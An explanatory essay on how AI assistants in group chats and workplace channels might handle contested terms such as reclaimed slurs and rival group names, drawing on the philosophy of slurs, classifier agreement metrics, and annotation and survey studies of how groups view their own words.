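# How AI assistants should handle conflicting language norms in a conversation or community

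## What is a conflict of language norms, and when does an assistant face one?

A language norm is a shared expectation about which words are acceptable, from whom and in what setting. A conflict of language norms arises when participants in a conversation hold different norms, so that a word one person finds ordinary, or even affectionate, strikes another as an insult. AI assistants face these conflicts when they take part in group conversations and have to choose words while the dispute is still going on.

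Suppose four friends share a group chat. Owen, who is gay, jokes about his own cooking and calls himself the f-word (the anti-gay slur). Marcus, who is also gay, asks him to stop, because boys at his school used to shout it at him. Hannah defends Owen, writing that it is his word and he was only talking about himself. Thirty messages later, Tom opens the chat and asks the group's AI assistant to summarise what he missed.

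Tom's request is routine, but the answer is hard to word neutrally. "Owen used a homophobic slur" adopts Marcus's view of what happened, while "Marcus objected to a joke" leans towards Owen's. Marcus has to read the word again if the assistant spells it out, but Hannah may take asterisks as a ruling against her. The assistant could write more precisely that Owen applied a reclaimed slur to himself, meaning one that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves or with pride. But Marcus may well deny that anyone has reclaimed this word.

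### Four kinds of conflict

Owen and Marcus disagree about a reclaimed slur, and both are in-group, meaning they belong to the group the word refers to. People outside that group are out-group. Membership depends on the word, so Marcus is in-group for the f-word but, unless he is autistic, out-group for "autistic". Many people follow a rule of thumb that in-group speakers may use a slur and out-group speakers may not. Philosophers dispute why membership should matter in this way, but even if we accept the rule, it doesn't settle this disagreement, because Owen and Marcus are both in-group.

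People also argue over rival names for a group, and these arguments need not involve a slur. One colleague writes "Latinx" in a draft invitation and another changes it to "Latino". A parent in a support forum says "person with autism" where an autistic adult says "autistic person". An assistant can usually leave out a slur, but it needs some name for a group to write about it, and each available name may annoy somebody.

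Other conflicts come from geography. An American tells an international team chat that she dropped her phone and calls herself a "spaz", meaning clumsy. A British colleague reads the word as a slur for disabled people. Both are right about how people use the word in their own countries. A sentence of explanation may resolve this conflict, but it would not resolve the one between Owen and Marcus, who already understand each other.

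People disagree about whether some political labels are slurs. "Cis", short for "cisgender", means "not transgender". Many people treat it as a plain description, the counterpart of "trans", but some of the people it describes call it a slur. Opinions are roughly reversed for "TERF" ("trans-exclusionary radical feminist"). People who apply that label often say it names a position, while many of those who receive it consider it abuse. An assistant that answers "yes, that is a slur" or "no, it is not" takes a side in the underlying political dispute, whether or not its developer intended that.

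A "contested term" is any word that some participants accept and others reject, whether or not it is a slur. The kinds of contested term overlap. For example, "queer" is a reclaimed slur to some people and an ordinary group name to others, while to some older gay men it is still the insult that strangers shouted from cars.

### Four things the assistant may be doing

The stakes also depend on the assistant's role in the conversation. When it writes in its own voice, such as in an invitation to Owen's birthday, it can nearly always avoid a contested term. It has fewer options when replying to someone who has already used one. If Owen calls himself the f-word in passing while asking for a recipe, the assistant has to repeat the word, comment on it or just give him the recipe.

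An assistant that quotes or translates has a duty to be accurate. A translator who turns a slur in a threatening message into a mild word has misreported the threat, and the person who receives the translation may misjudge the danger. Moderation differs in that the assistant acts on other people's speech, by hiding Owen's message or sending him a warning, so a mistake would harm Owen.

One request can combine several of these roles. In the summary Tom asked for, the assistant partly quotes the quarrel and partly describes it in its own words. If the group's administrator has also told the assistant to remove slurs, the assistant may have hidden the message Tom is asking about.

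Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word, which means describing someone or something with it, and mentioning it, which means quoting or discussing the word itself. Owen applies the f-word to himself, which is a self-directed use. Suppose the word occurs four times in the thread: once in Owen's joke, once when Marcus quotes the joke back to him, and twice in Hannah's argument that the word is Owen's to say. A text search would find all four, but only the first is a use. The other three are mentions, and none of the four is an attack on anybody. A mention can still be unwelcome, since Marcus may prefer not to see the word in Tom's summary even in quotation marks.

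### Where assistants meet several people at once

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) observes that most chatbot research still concerns one person talking to one system. Products have moved faster, especially in workplace chat. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an assistant that joins Slack, the workplace messaging service, as a team member. A single Claude interacts with everyone in a channel, anyone there can tag it with a request, and it remembers relevant information from the channels it is in. Hale's *'Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer'* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched it in June 2026 as a beta for business customers and that its advertised uses include summarising chats.

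OpenAI's ChatGPT works in Slack as well. *I used ChatGPT in Slack* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes turning team conversations into weekly status reports, which is Tom's request in an office setting. Since August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), a paying user can also set up a task that runs whenever a message arrives in a Slack channel where someone has added ChatGPT. The assistant may then process a quarrel that nobody asked it to read. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reported in late September that ChatGPT was also coming to Microsoft Teams.

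The same problem can arise more slowly in shared documents. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, described a workspace where people and ChatGPT edit and comment on the same pages. It was then rolling out to Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. Two editors who keep changing "Latinx" to "Latino" and back could each ask the assistant to make the terminology consistent. OpenAI is retiring ChatGPT's separate group chats, and nobody has been able to start or join one since 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

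The main case in private messaging is Meta AI on WhatsApp. Members can call it into a group chat by typing "@Meta AI", as the digital-rights organisation EFF explains, and WhatsApp advertises summaries for people with many unread messages. The feature may not work in every group. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) collected complaints from September that the tag had stopped responding. Meta had not confirmed any change, and WhatsApp's help pages still listed the feature. One possible explanation is a setting called Advanced Chat Privacy, which blocks the tag in any chat where someone has switched the setting on.

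Assistants also answer in public. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users in some markets can bring Meta AI into public posts, much as X users can with the chatbot Grok, according to Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026). A reply there reaches readers who never joined the conversation, and nobody knows their views on the word.

Two parties can set rules for an assistant in these places. The host platform is the service where the conversation takes place. The operator is the business or person who deploys the assistant and gives it standing instructions. When a company adds Claude to its Slack channels, Slack is the host platform and the company is the operator. On WhatsApp, Meta is both the host platform and the operator.

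The products also differ in how much of the conversation the assistant can see. Claude Tag builds up context over time, so it could in principle learn that a team has joked in a certain way for years. When someone tags Meta AI, it reads only what people explicitly share with it and has no access to the group's message history, as The News International noted. If Hannah tagged it and asked whether Owen had done anything wrong, it might not have been told that Owen and Marcus are gay.

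An assistant that follows a whole conversation has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. Shen and colleagues built a system in which a small language model reads a short window of recent messages after each new message and picks one of six actions: stay silent, offer emotional support, make a suggestion, correct a fact, add background knowledge, or do "style balancing", which includes adjusting the tone and resolving interpersonal conflicts to keep the group in harmony. A larger model writes a reply only if the small one picks an action other than silence. They trained and tested the small model on 2,500 segments from nearly 50 real group chats, all in English, with the members' consent.

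The design is a sensible way to save computation, but it could go wrong in a case like Owen's. A short window might open with Marcus's complaint and leave out the joke that prompted it. Another component rewrites personal information before the conversation reaches the larger model. If it replaced Owen's mention of being gay with something more general, the larger model would lose the fact that Hannah's defence depends on. The system's replies averaged 4.72 out of 5 for quality, but the judge was a language model, and people on the losing side of an argument might have rated them differently.

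### Measuring mistakes and disagreement

Much of the evidence about contested terms comes from moderation classifiers, which are programs that score or label text as hateful, toxic or acceptable. A false positive occurs when a classifier flags acceptable text as a violation, for example by labeling a British user's message that he is "stepping outside for a fag", meaning a cigarette, as homophobic abuse. Owen's joke is also a false positive under any policy that allows self-directed use.

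Researchers often compress a classifier's performance into one number, the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are violations, with recall, the share of real violations that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either of its components is low. In a hypothetical set of 100 messages that contain a slur, 10 are attacks and 90 are acceptable. Two classifiers sort them as follows.

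| | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Attacks missed | 2 | 6 |
| False positives | 12 | 1 |
| Precision | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 8/10 = 0.80 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The two programs have the same F1 score but would feel very different to use. The strict one silences twelve people who did nothing wrong, while the lenient one lets six out of ten attacks through. F1 also doesn't account for who the twelve are, so the score would be the same whether they were all gay men talking about themselves or the errors had fallen at random.

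Both precision and recall presuppose that someone has already decided which ten messages are attacks. Researchers usually give that job to human annotators, and then check how far the annotators agree. Raw percentages can mislead here, because two people who label at random will still coincide some of the time. Agreement scores correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

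so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Suppose two annotators read ten messages, each calls five of them offensive, and they give the same label to eight. Observed agreement is 0.8, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If each annotator instead calls only one message offensive, and they pick different ones, they still agree on eight. But because both label nearly everything acceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

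A low score can mean that the annotators were careless, had vague instructions, or hold different norms. Owen and Marcus would label the joke differently even if both were careful, and no amount of training in the task would make them agree. In that case, a classifier's F1 score partly measures how well it matches whichever annotators supplied the labels.

### Three candidate rules

An assistant might follow any of three fairly obvious rules when Tom asks for his summary. It could follow the host platform's written policy on which words are acceptable. It could adopt whatever norm the members of that chat, channel or forum have settled on, in writing or by habit. Or it could follow a most-sensitive-party rule, and avoid a word for everyone if any participant objects to it.

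## Why can the same word be an insult from one speaker and not from another?

Whichever rule the assistant follows, someone has to judge what Owen was doing when he called himself the f-word. Suppose he wrote "Burnt the rice again, I'm such a f—", with the slur spelled out. If a stranger had shouted the same word at him from a car, everyone in the chat would call it an insult. Philosophers of language disagree about why the two uses differ. Some think the insult is part of the word's meaning, but they have to explain how Owen can use the word without insulting anyone. Others think the word offends because it is banned or because of how it sounds, which leaves open why it was objectionable in the first place.

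### Is the insult part of the meaning?

In 2008 the philosopher Christopher Hom proposed that a slur makes a claim about the person it describes, a view he still defends in *Inflammatory Content* (2025). His formula, which Marques quotes in *Pejoratives & Oughts*, comes to this for a slur aimed at a group G:

"X is a [slur]" = X ought to suffer certain kinds of discrimination, because X has certain bad properties, because X belongs to G.

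Prejudiced institutions and ideologies determine which kinds of discrimination and which properties a slur's meaning includes. Speakers don't need to know these details, just as people can talk competently about water without knowing its chemistry. This explains how a slur can demean people even when the speaker bears them no ill will, and why some slurs are stronger than others. A slur for suburban white women in North America is milder than one for black Americans because society has treated the two groups differently.

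Nobody deserves mistreatment for belonging to a group, so on this theory a slur is true of nobody. So Owen's sentence is false, even though he is gay. That sounds odd, but Hom thinks the alternative is worse. If the slur only meant "gay man", then "all gay men are f—s" would be a necessary truth, and a bigot who said it would be right.

Marques argues that, on standard accounts of "ought", Hom can't hold both that institutions fix a slur's meaning and that slurs apply to nobody. "Ought" normally means "ought according to some set of rules", as in "guests ought to take their shoes off". If homophobic institutions supply the rules, then gay men ought to suffer discrimination according to those rules, and the slur applies to them.

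Hom has the hardest time explaining why slurs offend even in sentences that don't apply them to anyone. "Owen is not a f—" and "Is Owen a f—?" are both offensive, though "Owen is not a plumber" commits the speaker to nothing about plumbers. Putting a slur in quotation marks doesn't reliably prevent offence either. Even a common Mandarin filler word has caused offence because it sounds like the n-word.

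Hom replies that understanding such a sentence forces the hearer to sort people the way a bigot does, if only to deny that Owen falls in the category. By choosing the word, the speaker also suggests that this way of sorting people is legitimate. This explains denials and questions well, but not the Mandarin word, which doesn't sort anybody. For such cases Hom adds "linguistic ventriloquism", in which a speaker says something technically innocent to evoke the slur's content while keeping deniability. Because bigotry is common, hearers suspect ventriloquism even where there is none. This is plausible, but it explains the offence more by what hearers suspect about the speaker than by what the word means.

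The theory also has to explain how Owen's message can be friendly. Hom treats reclaimed uses as protest. When a gay man says something that literally means he deserves mistreatment, his friends look for a reason. He might hate himself, have absorbed the prejudice or have a poor sense of humour. If none of these fits, they conclude that he is presenting the ideology in order to reject it. When a straight man says it, bigotry is a much simpler explanation. This account fits a protest banner better than Owen's remark about burnt rice, which has no visible politics and which Marcus might roughly describe as showing a poor sense of humour.

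### Is it only that people have banned the word?

In 2013, Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore drew the opposite lesson from quotation. They argued that if a slur can offend even when quoted, the offence can't come from its meaning, because quoting a word doesn't commit anyone to what it means. In their view, slurs offend because people have banned them, and uttering one breaks the ban. If this view, called prohibitionism, is right, the f-word could mean exactly what "gay man" means. Owen's joke would be acceptable if the ban exempts gay speakers, but the stranger in the car would have no exemption.

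The account seems to get the order of events wrong, though it is simple and fits how people police slurs. People usually ban a word because speakers have been doing harm with it, so the ban can't be the source of that harm. If everyone in a town used the f-slur and nobody objected, there would be no ban to break, yet the word would still help to keep gay people down. Elisabeth Camp objected in 2013 that a ban also fails to separate slurs from swear words. For example, a teacher who swears in assembly breaks a rule without insulting any group.

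Lepore has since moved to a different explanation. The Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022) summarises a lecture in which he traced the offence to negative associations that a sound or spelling triggers. He and Una Stojnić developed the idea in their book *Inflammatory Language* (2025). It easily explains why the Mandarin word can offend, since it sounds nearly the same as the slur. It explains less well Hom's example of racists using "Monday" as code for the n-word, which conveys the insult even though "Monday" sounds nothing like the slur. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, argues that a sound gives offence because hearers recognise it as a particular word.

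The dispute matters for whether asterisks help. If the spelling triggers the associations, removing most of the letters should weaken them. If the harm comes from recognising the word, asterisks may not help Marcus, because he will still recognise it.

### What happens when people reclaim a slur?

Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that reclaimed uses of slurs are ironic. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour echoes a forecast or a hope while making it obvious that she rejects it. Bianchi argues that in-group speakers likewise echo the people who used the slur against them, in contexts that make their rejection plain. The word keeps its hateful meaning, but the speaker doesn't endorse it. This describes well how reclamation might begin, but it is less convincing for friends who have greeted each other with a slur for ten years, since they are hardly echoing bigots each time they do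 so.

Robin Jeshion argued in 2020 that reclamation gives a word a second meaning, making it ambiguous in the way "bank" is. She distinguishes two kinds. In pride reclamation, people use the word openly to declare pride in who they are, and the new meaning can spread until outsiders use it too, as with "queer" in "queer studies". In insular reclamation, people use the word among themselves to express camaraderie and don't invite outsiders to use it. The usual example is the n-word. Owen's use of the f-word looks insular, so Marcus could march under a "queer" banner and still object to Owen's joke without contradicting himself.

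Jusińska, in *Slur Reclamation*, combines the two accounts after examining the histories of "queer" and the n-word. She accepts that the meaning changes and uses Bianchi's account of irony to help explain how. If she is right, a word can be partway through this change, with some speakers still hearing an ironic echo of the insult and others hearing an ordinary word.

Ambiguity has trouble explaining why Hannah can't use the f-word in its friendly sense, when anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river. Philosophers call this the reclamation worry, which Anderson and Lepore raised in 2013. Katherine Ritchie suggested in 2017 that a reclaimed slur contains something like the pronoun "we", which an outsider can't truthfully use. Cepollaro (2017), in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, considers such elaborate meanings unnecessary. Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025), in *A metapragmatic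 stereotype‐based account of reclamation*, appeal instead to metapragmatic stereotypes, which are shared beliefs about what sort of person uses a word and what they use it to do. Hannah's problem would then be that listeners expect something different from a straight person who says the f-word, even if the word has a friendly meaning.

The irony account faces a similar objection. A straight friend whose views everybody knows could echo homophobes just as clearly as Owen does, and some listeners would still wince. Stojnić and Lepore raise this objection to both accounts, saying that out-group speakers find it virtually impossible to make their attitude clear, however favourable the setting. Hom thinks they exaggerate, and points out that gay people deliberately opened up the word "gay" so that anyone could use it.

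A different approach looks at what speakers do to each other with slurs. In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt argues that an ordinary slur assigns the target a subordinate role in the conversation and the speaker a dominant one. The stranger in the car does this to Owen. When Owen applies the word to himself, he would have to fill both roles, which may be part of why it comes across as a joke. Bianchi has also moved in this direction, describing in *Call me by my name* (2024) how derogatory slurs help shape the identities of their targets, their speakers and the people who merely hear them, such as Hannah and Tom in our chat.

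### Who is allowed to reclaim one?

All these accounts use "in-group" as though it were clear who belongs. Luvell Anderson's chapter *Calling, Addressing, and Appropriation* (2018) ties permission to a community of practice, meaning people who do things together and have developed shared ways of talking. He argues that a speaker in such a community can address a friend with the n-word without calling him one. On his view, belonging to the targeted group isn't enough. A gay man who joined the chat yesterday might not have permission to greet Owen with the f-word, because he hasn't taken part in the habits that make the greeting friendly.

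That seems true, but communities of practice have unclear boundaries, and most people belong to several. Owen may have picked up the joke from other friends, who all talk like that, and repeated it in a chat where Marcus never agreed to it.

Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) argue in *Who Reclaims Slurs?* that outsiders can also reclaim slurs in some special circumstances, so the rule restricting reclamation to the in-group is only an approximation. Hom offers a possible example. People have told him that members of some Latino communities use the reclaimed n-word with African Americans without causing offense. He suggests that this works because those speakers commonly experience the same sort of bigotry, so listeners can easily find a friendly explanation. His evidence is a few conversations, so it can't show how common such acceptance is, but even one real case would show that a speaker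 doesn't have to belong to the group to reclaim a slur.

### Two cases where the accounts come apart

Every account is compatible with excusing Owen when he is among friends who know him and don't mind. The accounts differ more when listeners lack information or disagree. Listeners lack information if a user called "guest41" posts Owen's sentence under a public recipe and nobody knows who guest41 is. They disagree in the group chat, where everyone knows Owen is gay but Marcus objects.

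| Where the insult or the permission comes from | guest41 posts the sentence | Marcus objects to Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory meaning, with protest | The sentence has a hateful meaning, and readers must guess whether guest41 is protesting | Owen has put gay men in general forward as targets, including Marcus |
| Prohibition | guest41 either has an exemption or doesn't, and readers can't tell | It depends on whose bans and exemptions count |
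| Irony | The irony fails unless something in the message signals it | Owen's irony can succeed and still hurt |
| Second meaning | The sentence is ambiguous, and a friendly reading would be safer with "queer" | The word may have a second meaning for Owen and not for Marcus |
| Community practice | It depends on whether the recipe's readers form a community with such a habit | It depends on whether this chat ever had the habit |

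Using a slur for oneself is some evidence that the speaker belongs to the group and means the word in a friendly way, but it doesn't establish either, so guest41 may not be gay. A straight man could type the same sentence as Owen, calling himself the f-word for burning dinner or crying at a film. His joke would work only if being gay were shameful. On Hom's account this is plainly derogatory, and it isn't the irony Bianchi describes either.

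Marcus's objection is harder, because no fact about Owen is missing. Davis and McCready (2020), in *The Instability of Slurs*, distinguish the offence a slur causes, which comes from the history and attitudes it brings to the listener's mind, from derogation, which depends on what listeners infer about the speaker's attitudes and intentions. Marcus can know that Owen means no harm and still be reminded of the school corridor. In that case Owen has offended him without derogating him. Hannah's defence that Owen was only talking about himself answers a charge of derogation, which Marcus may not have made.

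Under prohibitionism, the quarrel looks more like a dispute over how a group sets its rules. If gay people as a group decide when the f-word is acceptable, Owen and Marcus have an equal say, and they disagree. The theory explains the word's offensiveness by a ban on its use, but it offers no obvious way to settle their disagreement.

### Disputes about which word to use

Some arguments over words look like arguments over facts. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, and both may be saying something true, because Oscar has a lower threshold for "spicy". But they still disagree about whether they should use "spicy" for this chili. The choice matters in a kitchen, because people stop adding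 spice once everyone calls the dish spicy.

Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker presses for their preferred way of using a word by using it that way, without openly discussing how it should be used. A factual dispute about usage is different. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in your country, you can point to a man across the room and say "he's tall". Someone who contradicts you may be making a factual claim about the local standard, which a survey could settle. Oscar and Callie disagree about where to set their standard, so a survey wouldn't resolve their dispute.

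In an example from *Contested Slurs*, by the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, a woman remarks that "Orientals" have an incredible work ethic. Her listener asks her not to use that term because it has become derogatory. She replies that she knows it isn't politically correct, but that it's just what they're called and she means nothing rude by it.

The speaker and the listener disagree about what the two of them should call these people, which makes this a metalinguistic negotiation, though both seem to be reporting facts. She says what people call the group, and the listener says what the word has become. Even if they agreed on how many people still say "Oriental", how many of those it describes dislike it, and when opinion changed, she could go on using the word. Her phrase "just what they're called" makes the disagreement hard to see because it presents her preference as a report of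 usage. Settling on another name would also solve only part of the problem, since "East Asians have an incredible work ethic" is still a stereotype.

Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values work like this. But he objects that Plunkett and Sundell get the justification backwards when they say people negotiate the best use of a word on the basis of its existing social role. That criticism may be fair for words like "good", where people want to know what really is good, but it is weaker for the name of a group. The main reasons people give for dropping "Oriental", for example, include its history and how people now hear it.

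People can also disagree about what the word "slur" should cover. Two people who argue over whether "cis" is a slur may agree about who says it, to whom and in what tone. Because calling a word a slur tends to stop people from using it, they are partly arguing about whether others should stop saying "cis".

### What follows for a speaker that belongs to no human group

An AI assistant isn't a member of any group that slurs target. On Hom's theory, a slur is no milder coming from an assistant, because institutions fix its meaning regardless of the speaker's attitudes. But an assistant can't use the word as a protest, because it isn't a member of the group. Owen's friends reach a friendly reading because he has made himself a target, which an assistant can't do. If an assistant used the f-word, readers might suspect that a person was speaking through it.

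Under prohibitionism, the assistant is another speaker with no exemption from the ban on slurs. If the ban extends to quotation, the assistant breaks it just by quoting Owen's message to Tom. On Lepore's later view, a slur can trigger its associations without a human speaker. Hom illustrates this with wind that blows through a windmill and happens to make the sound of a word. A slur in a chat window would trigger the same associations whether Owen or a program typed it, although readers might then react differently to each.

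Bianchi's irony works only if readers think the assistant has attitudes of its own, because otherwise they won't hear it as rejecting anything. Under Jeshion's distinction, whether an assistant can use a word in its new sense depends on how the word was reclaimed. Once pride reclamation has opened "queer" to everyone, an assistant can use it in the new sense as easily as Hannah can, but neither can do so with a word that has undergone insular reclamation.

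Accounts based on practice are the least settled on whether an assistant could use these words. If taking part in a community gives a speaker standing, an assistant that had spent years in a team's channel might have a better claim to the team's in-jokes than a gay colleague who joined this morning. Few people would accept the same conclusion about the f-word. Cepollaro and López de Sa don't exclude all outsiders, so on their view an assistant's lack of membership wouldn't by itself rule it out. But Hom explains the Latino exception by those speakers' experience of similar bigotry, which an assistant doesn't have.

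## Do people agree about their own group's words, and how do those words affect listeners?

An assistant has no standing of its own to use or excuse a slur, but it could defer to the people the word refers to. If nearly all gay men were comfortable with jokes like Owen's, the assistant could tell Tom that the joke was ordinary and Marcus was unusually upset by it. If nearly all disliked them, it could side with Marcus. Both answers assume that gay men share a view of such jokes.

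### Do members of a group agree about slurs?

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word, an insult for women. They collected about 12,000 posts from X, added examples from existing hate speech datasets, and chose 100 texts for each word, mixing texts that an automated classifier rated highly toxic with texts it rated harmless. Every annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they worked on.

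Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Fifty-four people answered a screening survey, 21 completed the annotation and seven of those gave interviews. The researchers don't claim that these people represent anyone else, and one of their aims was to challenge the idea that a small sample can represent a community.

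Annotators saw only the text of each post, without the author's profile or the surrounding thread. They first assumed the author was in-group and said whether the slur was reclaimed, using Jeshion's distinction between pride and insular reclamation. They then said whether the use was derogatory, who the slur targeted, and what the author was doing with it, such as quoting or being sarcastic. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author was in-group and then if the author was out-group.

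Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score where 0 means chance level, was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These scores are close to the averages over all the questions, five of which appear here.

| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, and in which way? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
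| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Report the post if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report the post if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

All of these scores are low, since researchers consider 0.80 high. Agreement scores can also fall when annotators give nearly every text the same label, but these annotators didn't. For example, 57% of the judgments on the f-word called the use derogatory, as did 46% of those on the n-word. Annotators found it especially difficult to agree on whether a slur was reclaimed. All the annotators of a word gave the same answer for only 3 to 7% of posts, and that answer was almost always that the slur wasn't reclaimed.

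When annotators imagined an out-group author instead of an in-group one, however, the share of judgments in favour of reporting rose from 29% to 56% for the f-word, from 24% to 54% for the n-word and from 41% to 56% for the b-word. The usual rule of thumb about in-group and out-group speakers therefore describes a real tendency, but many judgments went against it. More than a quarter of the judgments on the f-word favoured reporting even an in-group author, and more than two-fifths opposed reporting an out-group one.

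The score of −0.06 for the n-word is surprising because it means that Black annotators agreed no better than chance about which posts by non-Black authors to report. This may be because many of the posts quoted or discussed the word. Some annotators may have wanted to report any outsider who typed it, while others considered how it was used.

It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from different norms, because some of it comes from missing information. One annotator connected a joke about women who "want a lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the b-word for an actual dog or the f-word for cigarettes. Annotators might have agreed more if they had seen the whole conversation, as an assistant sometimes can. They also had no training, so they may have understood the questions differently. Having each person label some posts twice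 would help show how much of the disagreement was noise.

The interviews suggest that norms differ too. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed by cisgender gay men, a group they weren't part of. A person can therefore be the target of a slur without belonging to the group that reclaimed it. Another interviewee found the English f-word more "chic" than slurs in their own language. Interviewees who had annotated the b-word had noticed that older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger speakers more often reclaim it.

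One interviewee faced a dilemma much like the one in our chat. They weren't sure whether a moderator should remove a post that hurts somebody if removing it also harms the people who use the word among themselves. They said, "I don't know what a better world would be like."

Only about 9% of judgments described the slur as self-directed, as it was in Owen's message. Self-direction was still one of the strongest predictors of whether annotators would report a post, although the measure used doesn't show whether it made them more or less likely to do so. Twenty-one annotators are too few to estimate what share of gay men would side with Marcus. The study does show that choosing annotators from the right group isn't enough to produce agreement, even when most of them come from the same professional networks.

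### Do they agree about names?

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks Hispanic adults what they like to be called. Its latest survey ran from 6 to 16 October 2025 and covered 4,923 people, according to CALÓ News. Axios' *Survey* (2026) reports that, overall, 54% prefer "Hispanic", 30% prefer "Latino", 14% have no preference, and "Latinx" and "Latine" get 1% each.

These figures don't settle the argument between the colleagues who keep changing "Latinx" to "Latino" and back. "Latino" isn't the majority's choice either, and the survey doesn't show that people who prefer one of the two common names object to the other. People also describe themselves differently from how they describe the group. When Pew Research Center asked which label they used most often for themselves, 35% named their place of origin or heritage, such as Salvadoran, and another 18% combined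 it with "American". In an invitation to five colleagues from El Salvador, "Salvadoran" might suit the guests better than any of the names the editors are arguing over.

*Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noé-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports on an earlier, more detailed survey about "Latinx", in which Pew questioned 5,078 Hispanic adults in November 2023. Only 47% had heard of the word, and 4% had used it to describe themselves. Of those who had heard of it, 75% said that people should not use it for the Hispanic or Latino population, up from 65% in 2019, when fewer people knew the word.

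Among lesbian, gay and bisexual Latinos, 13% had called themselves Latinx, compared with 4% of Latinos overall. This fits supporters' view that the word includes people whom the older names leave out. Critics say that English speakers are imposing it and that it doesn't follow the rules of Spanish. A majority vote would favour the critics, but it would give the least weight to the people supporters want the word to include.

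Only 24% of people who call themselves Latinx prefer "Latinx" or "Latine" as the name for the whole population. An assistant could therefore call Ana Latinx, because she calls herself that, and call the group Latino in the same text. Many people who use "Latinx" for themselves might see nothing inconsistent in that.

Which term the autism community prefers depends on who counts as part of it. In a study first published online in 2015, Lorcan Kenny and colleagues surveyed 3,470 people in Britain, including autistic adults, parents and professionals. Many autistic adults endorsed "autistic", but far fewer professionals did. Almost half of the professionals endorsed "person with autism", which was less popular with autistic adults and parents. An assistant that learned its vocabulary mainly from clinical guidelines could adopt the professionals' preference as if it were the community's.

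### Should a group give up a reclaimed word?

Groups sometimes try to change their own language norms. In July 2007 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, held a mock funeral for the n-word at its convention in Detroit. It wanted everyone to stop using the word, including Black musicians and comedians. Anderson and Lepore think slurs offend because people have banned them. On their view, the NAACP was asking Black speakers to give up their exemption from the ban.

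The case for burying a word rests mainly on how its use affects other people. When friends use a word every day, they keep it in circulation, children learn it, and outsiders cite the friends as their excuse for saying it. Some members of the group associate the word with threats and have to keep hearing it. Marcus could make this argument about the f-word without accusing Owen of anything.

Defenders of reclaimed words reply that if the targets of a slur stop using it, only people who mean it as an insult will still say it. They also point to the benefits for speakers. *Development and Validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale*, a study of gay people in Poland with samples of 362 and 141, distinguishes three motives: regaining control, being funny and strengthening relationships in the community. People who reclaimed slurs to strengthen relationships were more willing to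 take collective action, such as protesting, while people who did it for humour were less willing. These correlations don't show that joking makes anyone less political, but they suggest that someone who defends Owen's joke as resistance may be using an argument that fits people who reclaim words for other reasons.

Chance and colleagues open their paper with a quotation from the writer Jabari Asim, who describes struggles over the n-word as conflicts that people decide within themselves. That description fits someone deciding how to talk at home better than it fits a shared chat, where Owen's choice also determines what Marcus reads.

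The funeral didn't end the disagreement. Both interviewees who had annotated the n-word told Chance and colleagues that only in-group members should use it, a looser rule than a ban on everyone using it. One of them also distinguished the form ending in "-a", which Black speakers more often reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly signals malice.

### Does a reclaimed slur empower the person who uses it?

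Each side's argument is partly about the words' effects, and psychologists have tested some of these claims. Adam Galinsky and colleagues ran ten experiments for *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (2013) and found that people were more willing to call themselves by a derogatory name for their group when they thought of the group as powerful. Feeling powerful as an individual did not have this effect. People also felt more powerful after labelling themselves this way, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful.

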